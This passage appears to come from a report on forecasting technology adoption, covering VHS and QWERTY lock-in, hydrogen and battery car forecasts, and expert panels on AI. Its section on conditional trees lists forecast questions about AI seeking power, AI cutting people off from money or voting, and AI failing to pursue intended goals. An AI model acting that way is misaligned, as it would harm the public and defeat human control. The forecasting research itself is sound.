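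Cusumano and colleagues conclude that strategy, more than chance, gave VHS its early lead. The distinction matters less to an outside forecaster, because Arthur defines a small event as anything the observer cannot see, and a forecaster in 1975 could not see Sony turning Hitachi away. Only about ten large companies were choosing a format, so one private meeting could greatly affect the outcome, and there were too few choices for the accidents to average out.

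By mid-1977 it was public which companies had chosen VHS and which had chosen Beta, and a forecaster with the right data could have done well. Most people would buy a recorder from a television brand, so the brands' shares of colour television sales were a reasonable guide to their strength in the recorder market. In 1976 the companies that chose VHS sold nearly 60% of colour sets in Japan, against 37% for the Beta companies. In the United States the split was 49% to 41%. Leaving out the other brands, the VHS companies' share was 62% in Japan and 54% in the United States. VHS took 60% of worldwide production in 1978, whereas extrapolating from 1977 production would have given it 44%. This comparison overstates how good the method is, because we already know which indicator to choose.

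It was harder to foresee how completely VHS would win. Forecasters in 1980 and 1981 typically expected video recorder ownership to level off at 15 to 30% of homes in the late 1980s, but it reached 30% of American homes by 1985. Renting films on tape also became a large business, although one leading company had concluded in 1982 that Americans would not rent recorded tapes, and only 8% of American owners called such tapes important in 1983. Rental shops stocked mostly VHS, which gave buyers another reason to choose it. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would have won even without the shops, but that Beta might then have survived as a second format.

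Even a correct forecast of the winning format would have been a poor guide to profits. Sony started making VHS recorders in 1988, and according to a teaching case from NYU Stern, JVC earned little from its victory because it had shared the technology freely.

### Reactors and keyboards

Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons, make up more than four fifths of the world's operating power reactors. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that they owe this largely to early adoption and heavy development, although specialists considered other designs better. The US Navy adopted them early because it wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and it launched the first nuclear-powered one, the Nautilus, in 1954. The same programme produced America's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, which opened at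 Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

A forecaster in the early 1950s would therefore have learned little from the preferences of power companies, because the decisive customer was buying for submarines. Later, governments made most of the choices. France gave up its gas-cooled design for light water in 1969, while Canada kept building heavy-water reactors. Arthur modelled an endless line of buyers, whereas here a handful of national programmes made far fewer choices, which led to one dominant design and a few lasting exceptions.

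The keyboard contest was slower and had no single decisive buyer. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) starts with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The machine's metal typebars jammed if struck in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error. The gun maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the layout. David estimates that the United States had hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines without typebars were appearing, some with an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

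David's explanation centers on touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s and which teachers taught on Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. Typists learned QWERTY because most offices had it, which gave offices more reason to buy QWERTY machines. The new designs also made it cheap for manufacturers to offer a different keyboard, but typists still had to retrain to use one. Most of the leading makers of rival machines therefore offered QWERTY as an option between 1895 and 1905.

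In 1880 no one could have predicted which keyboard would win, but by 1890 a forecaster could have asked whether the machines or the typists' training would be harder to change. The training was the obstacle, and comparing the machines' speeds would not have revealed this.

David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball. Each ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, and every final share is equally likely, so the early draws matter a great deal but neither colour disappears. One colour takes over only if its chance of being drawn rises faster than its share of the urn. Early luck can therefore have lasting effects even in a market where several technologies survive.

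### Whether the winners were worse

Arthur and David both thought that QWERTY was a poor layout for touch typists. David called it "the wrong system" and cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the keyboard August Dvorak had patented in 1932 paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed this since 1990. They pointed out that Dvorak served in the Navy as a time-and-motion expert and was probably involved in the experiments. A 1956 test for the American government found that typists gained as much from extra practice on QWERTY as from retraining on Dvorak's keyboard. They argued that VHS won because buyers wanted longer recordings more than a slightly better picture. The table above gives them some support, since buyers abandoned the early leader within two years of getting an alternative.

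Liebowitz and Margolis also separated three claims that people confuse when they say that history matters. Early events may determine which of several equally good products wins, and nobody loses by it. A choice may turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. Or a market may settle on the worse product although people knew of a better one and could have switched at a reasonable cost. Only the last is a market failure that a government could have corrected, and they think it is rare, because someone can usually make money by preventing it. In the numerical example above, an owner of B could lock in the market by giving away three machines before the first buyer arrived, while an owner of A would have to give away five. Arthur's model rules this out by assuming that nobody owns either technology.

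One reply is that some technologies have no owner who could profit from a change. David notes that an employer had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take her new skill to another office. The wartime Navy, which ran the retraining experiment, had less of this problem because its typists could not easily leave.

Arthur makes a second reply in discussing steam cars, which is that a technology's quality depends on how many people have used and improved it. Petrol cars gained a lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two models were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. Comparing today's petrol engine with a steam engine that never had a century of development can't show which would have been better. The same problem applies to Cowan's reactors, and it also prevents anyone from showing that the losing design should have won.

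The evidence on video recorders favours Liebowitz and Margolis. Cusumano and colleagues found that neither VHS nor Beta kept an advantage in features, price or picture quality for long, although IIASA states flatly that Beta was the better technology. The evidence that adopting QWERTY was a costly mistake is weak, though its survival on devices without typebars shows how durable a standard can be.

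If the winner is usually the product buyers want, a forecaster can best prepare by asking them, as RCA did with its 200 recorders. If chance events early on decide the winner, knowing more about buyers helps much less. Video recorders were probably closer to the first case and reactors to the second.

### Picking winners before the end

van de Kaa and de Vries (2014), in *Factors for winning format battles*, tried to give forecasters a checklist. It has 29 factors in five groups:

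- the companies behind a format, such as their money and reputation
- the format itself, including its technical quality and the products that work with it
- strategy, such as pricing, timing and marketing
- other parties, including regulators, suppliers and existing users
- the market, for instance how much it costs to switch

The researchers applied the list of factors to USB against FireWire for connecting devices to computers, Wi-Fi against HomeRF and a cordless-phone standard for home networks, and AC-3 against MPEG-2 Audio for surround sound. They interviewed 15 people, some who had worked on the formats and others who had only followed the contest. Each person described the events and explained why formats won or lost. The interviewer then read out the factors the person had not mentioned and asked whether each could also have played a role. The researchers counted a factor if an interviewee,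 the documents and the news archives all supported it.

Van de Kaa and de Vries conclude that their list is more complete than earlier ones and that companies can use it to forecast winners more accurately. Their method supports the first claim better than the second. They chose only contests that had already produced a winner, which excludes cases like AM stereo radio in the United States, where several incompatible systems competed and none won enough adopters. Everyone they interviewed also knew the result, and a person who knows that USB won will easily remember its backers as committed and its timing as good.

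The small number of contests makes this worse. The market factors are the same for all rivals, so they can't be used to tell a winner from a loser, which leaves at most 23 factors. If each of these were matched to one format at random in each contest, it would match all three winners with probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1 in 12. About two of the 23 would then have a perfect record by luck.

In 1995, a forecaster using a checklist to predict the USB contest would have had to score "complementary goods" before anyone had made them. Apple had developed FireWire, yet in 1998 it launched the iMac with two USB ports and no FireWire port, and many more USB devices followed. A fair test of such a checklist would fix the weights in advance, give each format a probability while the contest was still open, and score the result later, as the tournament on self-driving vehicles did.

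Rahul Kapoor, who helped run that tournament, had earlier worked with Ron Adner of Dartmouth College to study why some new technologies replace old ones quickly while others take decades or fail. They examined ten generations of equipment for printing circuits on chips over 40 years and interviewed about 30 people from the industry. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that every new technology had performed better than the one it was meant to replace, so performance explained only a small part of the difference in speed.

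The larger part came from everything around the technology. A machine might be three or four times better, but its users could gain little until other suppliers improved the parts and materials it needed. Meanwhile, suppliers of the old technology might keep improving theirs. Substitution was fast when the new technology worked with existing equipment and the old one had little room to improve. It was slowest when the new technology needed a great deal of new equipment and the old one could still improve. Kapoor gives the example of hybrid cars, which needed no charging stations and initially gained buyers faster than electric cars.

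Chip makers had good information about all this and still made poor forecasts. In industry roadmaps, they predicted that a new technology would be in general use in three to five years. More often than not it took twice as long, and in many cases it never arrived. Ten technologies in one industry is a small sample, and Kapoor and Adner also explained outcomes they already knew. But they compared slow and failed technologies with fast ones instead of studying only winners, which makes their explanation more useful for forecasting.

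### How far the comparison with AI goes

Arthur's model applies best when rival technologies are incompatible and each adopter benefits from others choosing the same one. A VHS owner, for example, could not play a neighbour's Beta tapes. Driverless trucks fit these conditions less well, because a trucking company that uses them does not need its competitors to adopt them too, and they can share the road with trucks that have drivers.

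AI end states also share most of their parts. A better model for reading X-rays improves both the assistant that marks suspicious spots and the software that reports alone. Suppose, in Arthur's example, that each purchase of A also adds 0.8 to the value of B, and vice versa. Only the remaining 0.2 favours the leader, so the thresholds move from 3 and 5 to 13 and 23, and lock-in takes 299 purchases on average instead of 15. If 60% of buyers prefer A, its chance of winning rises from 73% to 99.5%. When rivals share components, chance matters less and buyers' preferences have more time to affect the outcome. If every improvement helped both equally, there would be no lock-in.

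Whole occupations are therefore unlikely to converge on one arrangement, as video recorders did on VHS. Different arrangements can prevail for different patients, roads and kinds of code, and perhaps for taxis and private cars. *An Agent-Based Computational Economics Approach To Technology Adoption Timing* (Warner and Caliskan-Demirag, 2011) cites work showing that smaller technologies can survive even where adopters do benefit from each other, if those benefits are local. It gives the Firefox and Safari browsers as examples. Forecasters should usually predict shares by segment instead of a single winner.

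The other large difference is the law, which gives companies deploying AI less freedom to ignore officials. In 1976 Japan's trade ministry suggested that JVC adopt Betamax, but JVC declined and left the choice to the market. By contrast, Germany requires a human supervisor for driverless cars, Medicare pays only when a physician does the final read, and in November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways. Warner and Caliskan-Demirag note that a dominant design, meaning one product type that takes over most of an industry's sales, may never emerge where governments step in.

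A law can also undo a lock-in that no subsidy would shift. In Arthur's example of lock-in, drivers on an island gradually settle on one side of the road, and small inducements can't move them. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight in September 1967. A forecaster who expects an end state to last because everyone has adapted to it should ask who has the authority to change it for everyone at once.

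The early sales lead in video recorders was misleading, and the number of AI assistants in use today is similarly weak evidence that AI will keep being used that way. Commitments by companies that others depended on were more informative. In trucking, those companies are the manufacturers and insurers, since a request from the manufacturer PACCAR was enough to put an observer back into Aurora's cabs.

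Kapoor and Adner's finding also fits the AI cases fairly well. Coding agents could use the tests, shared code and review systems that programmers already had, and they spread within about a year. Driverless trucks need depots, roadside help and new rules. While these are being put in place, the same advances in AI keep improving trucks with drivers. The combination of a human and an AI assistant could therefore last a long time, even in work where full autonomy would eventually perform better.

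The keyboard case resembles AI most closely in how skills create lock-in. QWERTY survived because it was harder to retrain typists than to change the machines. If hospitals trained fewer radiologists because software read most scans, reversing that decision would take more than a decade, counting medical school. If software companies stopped hiring beginners, they could have too few people able to check an agent's work some years later. Either change would make it expensive to return to closer human involvement, whether or not the new arrangement was better. The change would appear sooner in the number of people entering training than in the number employed, which still includes those who learned the job before the software arrived.

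## Hydrogen and battery cars: separate forecasts for each technology

The studies of keyboards and video recorders were done after the winner was known. For two of the technologies competing to replace the petrol car, one official body made separate forecasts in advance, and most of the outcome is now known. A fuel-cell car makes electricity on board from hydrogen. A battery car stores electricity from the grid. A plug-in hybrid stores enough grid electricity for short trips and also has a petrol engine.

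### What the National Research Council forecast

In 2005 Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, what it would take for hydrogen cars to make up a significant percentage of vehicles sold by 2020. The council's committee, which answered in 2008, was instructed to treat the "maximum practicable" number of hydrogen cars by 2020 as a goal and work out the money and policies needed to reach it.

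The committee assumed that fuel cells would meet their technical goals, that buyers would readily accept the cars, and that the government would support them until they could compete. On these assumptions, almost 2 million hydrogen cars would be on American roads in 2020 (0.7% of all cars), 5.5 million in 2023, 60 million in 2035 and more than 200 million in 2050 (about 60%). The committee called this an optimistic estimate, "not a forecast of what is likely or probable".

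The committee forecast that hydrogen cars would become as cheap as petrol cars over their lifetime in 2023. From 2008 until then, the government would have to spend about $55 billion: $40 billion for the extra cost of the cars, about $10 billion for hydrogen supply and $5 billion for research. Much of the technology was still far from its goals. The committee expected fairly proven fuel cells to cost about $100 per kilowatt in mass production, compared with the government's 2015 goal of $30. The fuel cells lasted 2,000 hours, and the goal was 5,000.

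The committee modelled hydrogen cars as competing only with steadily improving petrol cars. It modelled more efficient engines and biofuels separately, but left out battery cars and plug-in hybrids, partly because it lacked the resources. It also judged their costs and appeal too uncertain for it to be confident in any assumed rate of adoption.

The National Research Council's *Transitions to Alternative Transportation Technologies* (2010) filled part of this gap by assessing how ready plug-in hybrids were, how fast they could enter the market, and how much oil they would save. At the "maximum practical" rate, carmakers would have sold 10 million by 2024 and 132 million by 2040. Americans would have 40 million of them by 2030, in a fleet of about 300 million. The committee thought 13 million by 2030 was more realistic, and even that assumed government support would continue for decades.

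The maximum curve for plug-in hybrids was the 2008 hydrogen curve, moved three years earlier because batteries were closer to market. A reader comparing the two studies would therefore have learned little about which technology was more likely to win. The committee wrote that it was unclear whether batteries, hydrogen or biofuels would be most effective, and it recommended supporting all three.

### California's turn towards hydrogen

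California had been using regulation to push carmakers towards zero-emission cars. In 2002 General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and the US Justice Department won a court injunction against the programme. The next March, Automotive Fleet (2003) reported that the state was dropping its requirement that carmakers sell battery cars.

The new rules gave carmakers an alternative built around hydrogen. According to the California Air Resources Board's *ARB Modifies Zero-Emission Vehicle (ZEV) Regulation*, the industry could meet part of its obligation by producing about 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008, 2,500 in 2009–11, 25,000 in 2012–14 and 50,000 in 2015–17, for a total of 77,750. Carmakers could substitute battery cars for up to half of the fuel-cell cars.

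The industry largely shared this view of the future. *Hydrogen & FCV Implementation Storyline* (Hooks and Jackson, 2007), a study for the state, reported that many carmakers considered fuel-cell cars the "ultimate goal" among alternatives to petrol. In 2008, however, the regulators cut the number of zero-emission cars due by 2014 to 7,500, 70% below the 2003 target, according to Automotive Fleet (2008). The companies had said they needed more time to make both hydrogen and battery cars affordable.

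### What Americans bought

| Year | National Research Council's maximum | Fuel-cell cars registered | Plug-in hybrids registered | Battery cars registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Almost 2 million fuel-cell cars | 14,200 | 594,400 | 1,018,900 |
| 2023 | 5.5 million fuel-cell cars | 16,900 | 1,307,200 | 3,555,900 |
| 2024 | 10 million plug-in hybrids sold | No figure | 1,520,800 | 4,503,700 |

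The 2020 registrations are from the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *Vehicle Registration Counts by State*, a US government source. The later ones are from Northern Arizona University's *2023 Light-Duty Vehicle Registration Counts* and *2024 Light-Duty Vehicle Registration Counts by Vehicle Type (EV, PHEV, HEV)* (2026).

In 2020 the United States had about one fuel-cell car for every 140 in the hydrogen scenario, and the market has since shrunk. The Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership's *Webinar Recap* (2026) reports a little over 19,000 American sales and leases since 2012, only 233 of them in the first eight months of 2026.

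The IEA counted almost 130,000 fuel-cell vehicles worldwide at the end of 2025, including trucks and buses. All About Industries' *Forecast* puts the stock of electric vehicles, including plug-in hybrids, at just under 80 million, about 600 times as many. The gap in new sales is even wider. The figures by manufacturer in electrive's *Global H₂ vehicle sales rise by nearly 25%* (2026) add up to about 16,000 fuel-cell vehicles in 2025. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) reports sales of more than 20 million electric cars that year, a quarter of all new cars, and 65% of these ran on batteries alone.

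### Errors about the path and errors about cost

American sales of hydrogen cars are falling. If hydrogen were only delayed, they would be rising a few years behind schedule. Anyone who read the 2008 scenario as a prediction was therefore wrong about the path hydrogen would take, rather than the timing.

The scenario was much closer on the pace of adoption than on the technology. Battery cars and plug-in hybrids together reached 1.6 million in 2020 and 4.9 million in 2023, about four fifths and nine tenths of the committee's numbers for hydrogen cars. The match was partly luck, but the committee had based its curve on how fast earlier kinds of new vehicle had spread, and buyers of battery cars had generous tax credits for much of the period. A forecaster who had applied the same curve to all "cars that don't depend on petrol alone", without naming the technology, would have done well.

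The plug-in hybrid study was clearly wrong about battery costs. In 2010 battery packs cost $625 to $850 per kilowatt-hour, and the committee expected a fall of about 35% by 2020, to roughly $405 to $555, with only slow progress afterwards. It wrote that the potential for dramatic reductions "appears limited". In an IEA (2026) chart, pack prices from 2018 to 2025 never exceed $300. Small packs for hybrids tend to cost more per kilowatt-hour than large ones, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

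The committee knew that its forecast depended heavily on battery costs. Under its optimistic cost estimates, fuel savings from plug-in hybrids with a 40-mile electric range would not cover the yearly subsidies until 2040, after $408 billion of support. If the Energy Department met its much lower cost goal by 2020, the savings would cover the subsidies in 2024, after $24 billion of support.

There were only 1.5 million plug-in hybrids in 2024, against 10 million sold in the committee's maximum scenario, even though batteries became cheaper than it expected. One likely reason is that cheap batteries also made it affordable to drop the petrol engine, and the committee had not forecast cars without one. Its error about battery costs thus led to an error about which type of car would sell. In 2025 battery cars took 7.5% of American sales and plug-in hybrids 1.6%, according to Dwyer of the US Energy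 Information Administration (EIA). If plug-in hybrids keep selling at about 260,000 a year, roughly 3 million will be on the road in 2030, far short of the "realistic" 13 million.

Congress ended the tax credits for electric cars after September 2025, which slowed American sales. In the last quarter of that year, they were 45% lower than a year earlier. The EIA's *Hybrid sales rise while battery electric sales remain lower* (2026) found that both battery cars and plug-in hybrids had lost market share by the second quarter of 2026. The two together may still come close to 13 million by 2030, but the end of the credits makes that harder.

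### Scoring a forecast whose condition failed

The committee's figure of 2 million hydrogen cars described what could happen if the technology succeeded, buyers adopted it and the government supported it. Fuel cells did not come to dominate the market, and the government never spent the $50 billion or so that the committee thought deployment would need. The conditional forecast is therefore untested, and it would be unfair to call it wrong by a factor of 140.

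If any shortfall can count as a failure of the forecast's condition, no outcome can count against the forecast. An outsider should be able to check the condition on a fixed date, as with "if fuel cells cost less than $50 per kilowatt by 2015 and Congress spends $3 billion a year". The committee had most of the numbers needed to write such a condition, and it recommended a full reassessment in about 2015, before spending rose.

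Some of its intermediate claims are easier to check. It forecast that filling stations would be able to sell hydrogen for $3 a kilogram in 2015. In October 2026 the Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership reported that one Californian chain had cut its price from $36 to $25.99 at some stations and $29.99 at others. A kilogram takes a car about twice as far as a gallon of petrol, so $25.99 is like paying about $13 a gallon. This comparison isn't a clean test of the forecast, because the $3 price depended on many cars sharing the cost of the stations. David Park, the partnership's industry affairs director, calls the price "an issue of volume".

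California provides a partial test because it built hydrogen stations ahead of demand. According to the California Energy Commission, the network could serve about 34,300 hydrogen cars in 2025, when 14,128 were registered in the state. A shortage of pumps can't explain the low sales, but unreliable pumps might, since stations were working only about 60% of the time.

Path weights would have made the forecasts much easier to judge. On the Brier scale that the tournament on self-driving vehicles used, where lower is better, someone who had put 10% on the hydrogen path in 2008 would now score 0.02, while someone who had put 80% on it would score 1.28. It would take scores from many such contests to show that the first person was the better forecaster, since events with an 80% chance fail one time in five. The weights could also have combined the separate scenarios into a mixture forecast. With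 10% on hydrogen and almost no hydrogen cars otherwise, the expected number in 2020 would have been about 200,000, a tenth of the figure that readers of the 2008 study were likely to remember.

Nobody seems to have published such weights for the rival technologies at the time. The closest attempt was by a panel of five experts whom California's regulators appointed in 2006 (Kalhammer, Kopf and colleagues, 2007, *Status and Prospects for Zero Emissions Vehicle Technology*). The panel visited companies around the world and saw confidential information. According to the California Air Resources Board's *ARB Hears Progress Report on Technology for Zero-Emission Vehicles*, the panel projected the prospects of hybrids, plug-in hybrids, fuel-cell cars and battery cars. Judging the rivals side by side is the right starting point for path weights, but with only a projection for each technology, readers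 must still decide how likely each one is to win.

Critics ranked the technologies without giving numbers. An article in the environmental magazine Grist called hydrogen the most challenging of all alternative fuels. It considered plug-in hybrids the most promising route because they would travel three to four times as far as fuel-cell cars on the same renewable electricity. The article was right about hydrogen but wrong about the timing of ordinary hybrids, which it expected to become the dominant kind of car by 2020. That year, they made up less than 2% of registered American cars. Even in the second quarter of 2026, a record quarter for hybrids, they took only 16% of sales.

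### A reasonable hedge or a mistake

The National Research Council defended spending on hydrogen as part of a portfolio of technologies that would protect the country if any one of them fell short. The case was strong in 2008, when battery packs were expensive. In 2010 the council still thought a dramatic fall in their price was unlikely. If it had been right, electric cars would have remained a luxury, and a country without a hydrogen programme would have had few other ways to stop using oil in cars.

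The strength of this argument depends on how the government spends the money. Suppose research until 2015 costs $2 billion, about seven years of the Energy Department's hydrogen budget at the time, and deployment costs another $50 billion. Suppose also that the country gains $150 billion if hydrogen wins, a figure invented for this example. When the government has the option to stop in 2015 if hydrogen seems likely to lose, the research is worth funding as long as hydrogen has more than a 2% chance of winning. If the government commits the whole $52 billion in 2008, that chance must be more than about 35%.

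The example favours the staged plan because it assumes that the evidence in 2015 is reliable. The $150 billion must also be the gain over whatever would otherwise have replaced petrol, which is much smaller if batteries would have succeeded anyway. Still, the example shows that two people who disagree about hydrogen's chances, one at 5% and the other at 25%, should both support the research and oppose the full commitment. Only the decision about full commitment needs a precise path weight for hydrogen.

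The United States mostly took the cheaper course, funding research but never coming close to spending the full deployment budget. The federal spending therefore looks like a reasonable hedge that did not pay off.

California's record is easier to criticise. Its 2003 rules let batteries replace at most half of the required fuel-cell cars, although neither technology was ready and nobody had shown that hydrogen was more promising. ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency group, argued that hydrogen cars were decades from wide use even in the best case and that nearer-term technologies, such as plug-in hybrids, needed support too. The state may have delayed battery cars by dropping its requirement, though carmakers were already fighting it in court.

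The state also kept funding hydrogen stations after the evidence had turned against hydrogen cars. By September 2025 it had put $174 million into stations for cars, about $12,300 for each fuel-cell car registered there that April. A state law reserves at least 15% of one clean-transport fund for hydrogen stations every year until 2030. Yet the number of cars using them seems to be falling. The California Center for Jobs and the Economy cites 11,940 fuel-cell vehicles for 2025. Defenders of the spending can answer that these drivers bought their cars in good faith and need somewhere to refuel, and that the planned truck stations will also serve cars. The drivers' need to refuel is a good reason to keep existing stations open, but a weak reason to build more.

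### Where hydrogen is still in the running

Toyota has updated its fuel-cell car, the Mirai, for 2027 despite poor sales. Heptinstall (2026), in *Is the 2027 Toyota Mirai the last chance for hydrogen?*, reports that the company wants it to provide real-world data for commercial uses. Sales of fuel-cell cars in South Korea rose by 84% in 2025, to 6,802, after Hyundai launched a new model, but Koreans bought more than 200,000 electric cars that year.

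Heavy trucks are a more serious market for hydrogen than cars. Sales of fuel-cell commercial vehicles in China reached 7,797 in 2025, helped by a deadline for official pilot cities to meet their targets. A truck takes 40 to 80 kilograms of hydrogen per fill, compared with 1 to 5 for a car, so a few trucks can keep a station busy. The Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership's *Toyota Hits Eight-Minute Fill for Heavy-Duty Hydrogen Trucks* (2026) describes a truck that refuels in about eight minutes and then drives up to 450 miles.

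The IEA expects the world's stock of fuel-cell vehicles to triple by 2030, mainly because of Chinese and Korean policy, with trucks and buses using about 90% of the hydrogen. This is again a forecast for a technology that governments are paying for. The IEA's *Corrigendum* (2025) notes that fuel-cell trucks cost more to own than battery trucks, and sales of electric trucks more than doubled in 2025. A forecaster should therefore give hydrogen trucks a higher weight than hydrogen cars, but less than even odds of beating battery trucks, and should track the total cost of owning each kind of truck without subsidies.

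Demand for hydrogen is most secure where it doesn't compete with batteries. Refineries and fertiliser plants already use most of the roughly 100 million tonnes that the world consumes each year, nearly all of it made with high emissions. These plants will need hydrogen whichever type of car people buy, so the uncertainty is mostly about how quickly they will switch to cleaner hydrogen and at what cost. Cleaner hydrogen reached only about 1 million tonnes in 2025.

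## Expert panels: asking for forecasts scenario by scenario

The National Research Council worked out what would happen if hydrogen cars succeeded, but did not estimate how likely that was. A panel of forecasters can estimate both the probability of each scenario and what would happen under it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which includes Philip Tetlock, has run three projects of this kind on AI since 2022. None of them used the scenarios of human plus assistant, remote supervision and full autonomy, but the methods would work for those too.

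### How experts built conditional trees

Any question about AI has thousands of possible signposts, and most are of little use to a forecaster. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find the useful ones. They used an extreme question, whether AI will cause human extinction (defined as a world population below 5,000) by 2100.

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts, mostly people who work on AI risk, and three superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). In each interview, which took about an hour, the interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction. She then listed events that could happen by 2030, had at least a 10% chance, and would raise that probability a lot. She picked the best one, described it in more detail, and estimated the risk of extinction if it happened.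 Then she imagined that it had happened and did the same for 2050 and 2070. The result was a conditional tree, in which each event changes the odds of later events and of the final outcome.

Some experts expected powerful AI so soon that 2050 was too late to be useful, so the interviewers let them choose their own years. Experts who already thought extinction very likely could name events that would lower the risk instead. The experts tended to propose dramatic, improbable events rather than likelier, duller ones, and the interviewers later regretted not asking how probable each event was.

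The researchers then turned the suggestions into 75 questions that an outsider could settle. One began as a vague worry about AI taking control of people's lives. It would resolve as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country had frozen assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, kept at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election, or done one of several similar things.

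Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these answers, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose 13 questions, two of them from a forecasting website, for a longer survey. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each, and 11 experts answered a few chosen at random.

### What a question is worth

A good signpost has a real chance of happening and would change the forecast if it did. McCaslin and colleagues combined the two in a single number. Write $c$ for the event, $U$ for the final outcome and $p$ for the forecaster's current probability of $U$. The value of the question is

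$$P(c)\,D\big(P(U\mid c),p\big)+P(\text{not }c)\,D\big(P(U\mid \text{not }c),p\big)$$

$$D(q,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

$D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probability $q$ is from the old probability $p$. The formula averages this distance over the two possible answers. A forecaster who is already nearly certain has little left to learn, so the researchers divided the average by the most she could learn from any question, $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. The result is the percentage of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove.

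One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. They gave the question about frozen assets and blocked votes a 0.5% chance of resolving as "yes", and put the risk at 10% if it did. Their risk if it resolves as "no" must be about 0.05%, because the two risks, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 0.1%.

| | Chance | Risk of extinction | Distance from 0.1% | Chance times distance |
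|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.5% | 10% | 0.367 | 0.00183 |
| Event does not happen | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |

The last column adds up to 0.00198, which is 25% of the maximum of 0.00791 for someone who starts at 0.1%. The percentage is high for an event with a one in 200 chance because half of this forecaster's total risk comes from cases where the event happens. A question about an event that has a 20% chance and doubles the risk would reach only 1.3% of the maximum.

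The table gives average values for some of the questions.

| Question | Year | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response barely reduces the danger | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
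| Developers shut down an expensive AI that has been seeking power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| AI spending is high, experts find it very hard to make AI pursue the goals people intend, and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI is both highly capable and reliably pursuing the goals people intend | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| An AI passes the Turing test set out in a well-known bet | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

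The superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, learned most from questions about concrete harm. The experts, who put it at about 17%, learned more from questions about whether people can control AI.

The ranking is fragile. The second question in the table ranks as high as it does among the superforecasters only because of the answer given by the person in the worked example. Without that answer, the question's average would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%, below four other questions for 2030. Only four to six experts answered each question. A question the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half, to check their quick filter, ranked second among the experts for 2030.

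The comparison with existing questions is more reliable. The researchers also had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 tree questions in this comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions for 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites, a statistically significant difference. Almost half of the AI questions on the websites were about how fast AI would advance, compared with about a third of those from the interviews.

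### Three questions about end states

To apply the method to deployment, a researcher would replace extinction with a question such as which end state will prevail in American highway freight in 2040. She would interview truck makers, insurers, regulators, drivers and people who run control rooms, and ask each of them what would change their minds by 2030. Three questions that such interviews might produce are:

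- By the end of 2030, will a manufacturer of heavy trucks have let a customer run its trucks on American public highways with nobody aboard for twelve months in a row?
- By the end of 2031, will Medicare pay for the final read of any kind of scan that no physician has looked at?
- By the end of 2032, will a company with at least 10,000 robotaxis show that its cars needed an answer from a person less than once per 1,000 miles over a full year?

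The first is relevant to whether drivers leave the cab. The second distinguishes AI that assists radiologists from AI that replaces them for some scans. The third helps distinguish remote supervision from full autonomy, which a count of driverless cars can't do.

The same arithmetic works with three outcomes instead of two. Suppose a forecaster gives the truck question a 40% chance of "yes" and assigns these invented weights to the paths.

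| | Human plus assistant | Remote supervision | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| If "yes" | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| If "no" | 70% | 27% | 3% |

The question is worth about 14% of the maximum. Suppose she then considers whether more than half of new heavy trucks will have Level 2 driver assistance by 2030. She thinks this is 80% likely, and a "yes" would move her weights only to 48%, 41% and 11%, because better software helps trucks both with and without drivers. This question is worth less than 0.5% of the maximum, though it would be easier to settle and probably more popular on a forecasting website.

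### A panel that answers every month

The institute's second project is larger and simpler. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations who receive new questions each month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024, and saw a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%. The median expert also expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024.

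Both forecasts are about how fast AI will spread. The share of work hours that AI assists is a particularly poor guide to the end state, because AI that does a job alone leaves no work hours to assist. If a company replaced its customer-service staff with software, that share could fall. The ride-hailing forecast is a better guide because it rules out a driver in the car, but serving a fifth of all trips could take a few thousand remote staff or a hundred thousand.

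The experts disagreed a great deal. Across all questions where they could express uncertainty, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

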